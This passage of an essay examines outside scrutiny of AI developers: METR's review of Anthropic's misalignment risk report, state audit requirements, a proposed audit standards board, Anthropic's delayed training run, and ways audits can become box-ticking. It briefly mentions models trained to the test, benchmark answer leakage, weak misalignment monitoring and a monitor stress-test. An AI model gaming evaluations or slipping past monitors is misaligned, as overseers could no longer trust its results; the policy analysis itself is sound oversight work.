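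In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

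It is as if an inspector agreed that the children in a council's area were safe, but only because few dangerous people lived there, not because of the council's work. Anthropic's reassurance also may not last, because the company's own report lists among its limitations that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

The review was fairly light. It relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not yet have the access that the company announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. That counts in its favour, although suppressing the review would probably have embarrassed the company more than publishing it.

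### Compulsory audits and who would set the standard

Illinois will make some outside scrutiny compulsory by requiring yearly audits from 2028. Other legislatures have considered similar requirements and dropped them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, but legislators removed this after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill became law. The final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

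If auditors measure an AI company mainly against its own framework, a vague framework will be easy to pass, and a company that promises more will have more ways to fail. To deal with this, Manheim and colleagues propose an audit standards board, an independent body like those in aviation and accounting that would keep revising how auditors examine AI companies. They want auditors to look at how a company develops its models and at its safety culture, as well as at the finished product. American aviation regulators, for example, take account of how employees see safety at work.

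They also warn that industry-run audits lack credibility and that internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing". A board could develop the same faults if most of its members came from companies, which might happen because companies have much of the expertise.

Cotra doubts that there is much to audit yet, because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather investigators generate evidence by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for ways to test them. This is a good objection to a fixed checklist but a weaker one to the Illinois law, because the law would give even an auditor with poor methods a legal reason to be inside the company, which METR lacks.

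### The training run that Anthropic delayed

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

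No rule forced Anthropic to delay, so the delay is the best evidence so far that a developer can use its discretion cautiously. An organisation that cared only about compliance would have had no reason to wait. But the delay probably had only a small effect on the wider danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting.

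The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that could be wrong, and it does not measure what Anthropic's staff might achieve with six more weeks of security work, which may be the larger benefit. The delay also fell well short of the long and painful pause that would make Mowshowitz admit he was wrong about the company. January will be a harder test if the security work is unfinished and a rival has just released a better model, because Anthropic would have to decide whether to wait again and no outsider could require it to.

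### How an audit could become box-ticking

England's experience with child protection gives good reason to expect that audits of AI companies will drift towards paperwork. When Ofsted graded serious case reviews, the grades rose while the reviews filled up with recommendations that nobody could carry out. An AI company could similarly learn what its evaluators like to read, and could also train its models for the test without meaning to. Manheim and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that outsiders used to compare models. OpenAI had secret access to many of the questions and answers.

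The clearest sign of an empty audit would be that it never changed anything. To check for this, companies could record what they planned to do before each audit and what they did afterwards. If a year of audits led to no delayed releases, repeated tests or rewritten arguments, it would be hard to believe, after the incidents of 2026, that the company was already excellent. Anthropic's expected changes to its February report are the kind of effect to look for, though revising a report is easier than changing a launch date.

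Comparing evaluators' conclusions would also be informative. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. If two teams separately examined the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions, the audit would depend too much on who carried it out. Somebody should also check how the company chose its evaluators if every team always agreed with it.

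A company could test its auditors more directly by planting a fault, such as a known weakness in a monitoring system or records of a misbehaving model in a training log, and seeing whether they found it. OpenAI and METR have already run an exercise to stress-test OpenAI's monitors, and the same approach could be used to test auditors. An auditor who had only confirmed that the monitoring policy existed and that someone had signed it would miss the fault.

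Auditors could also ask employees in confidence what worried them most about a model, then compare the answers with the audit findings. The social workers who skipped the middle of the assessment form knew they were doing it, but this never showed up in the national figures.
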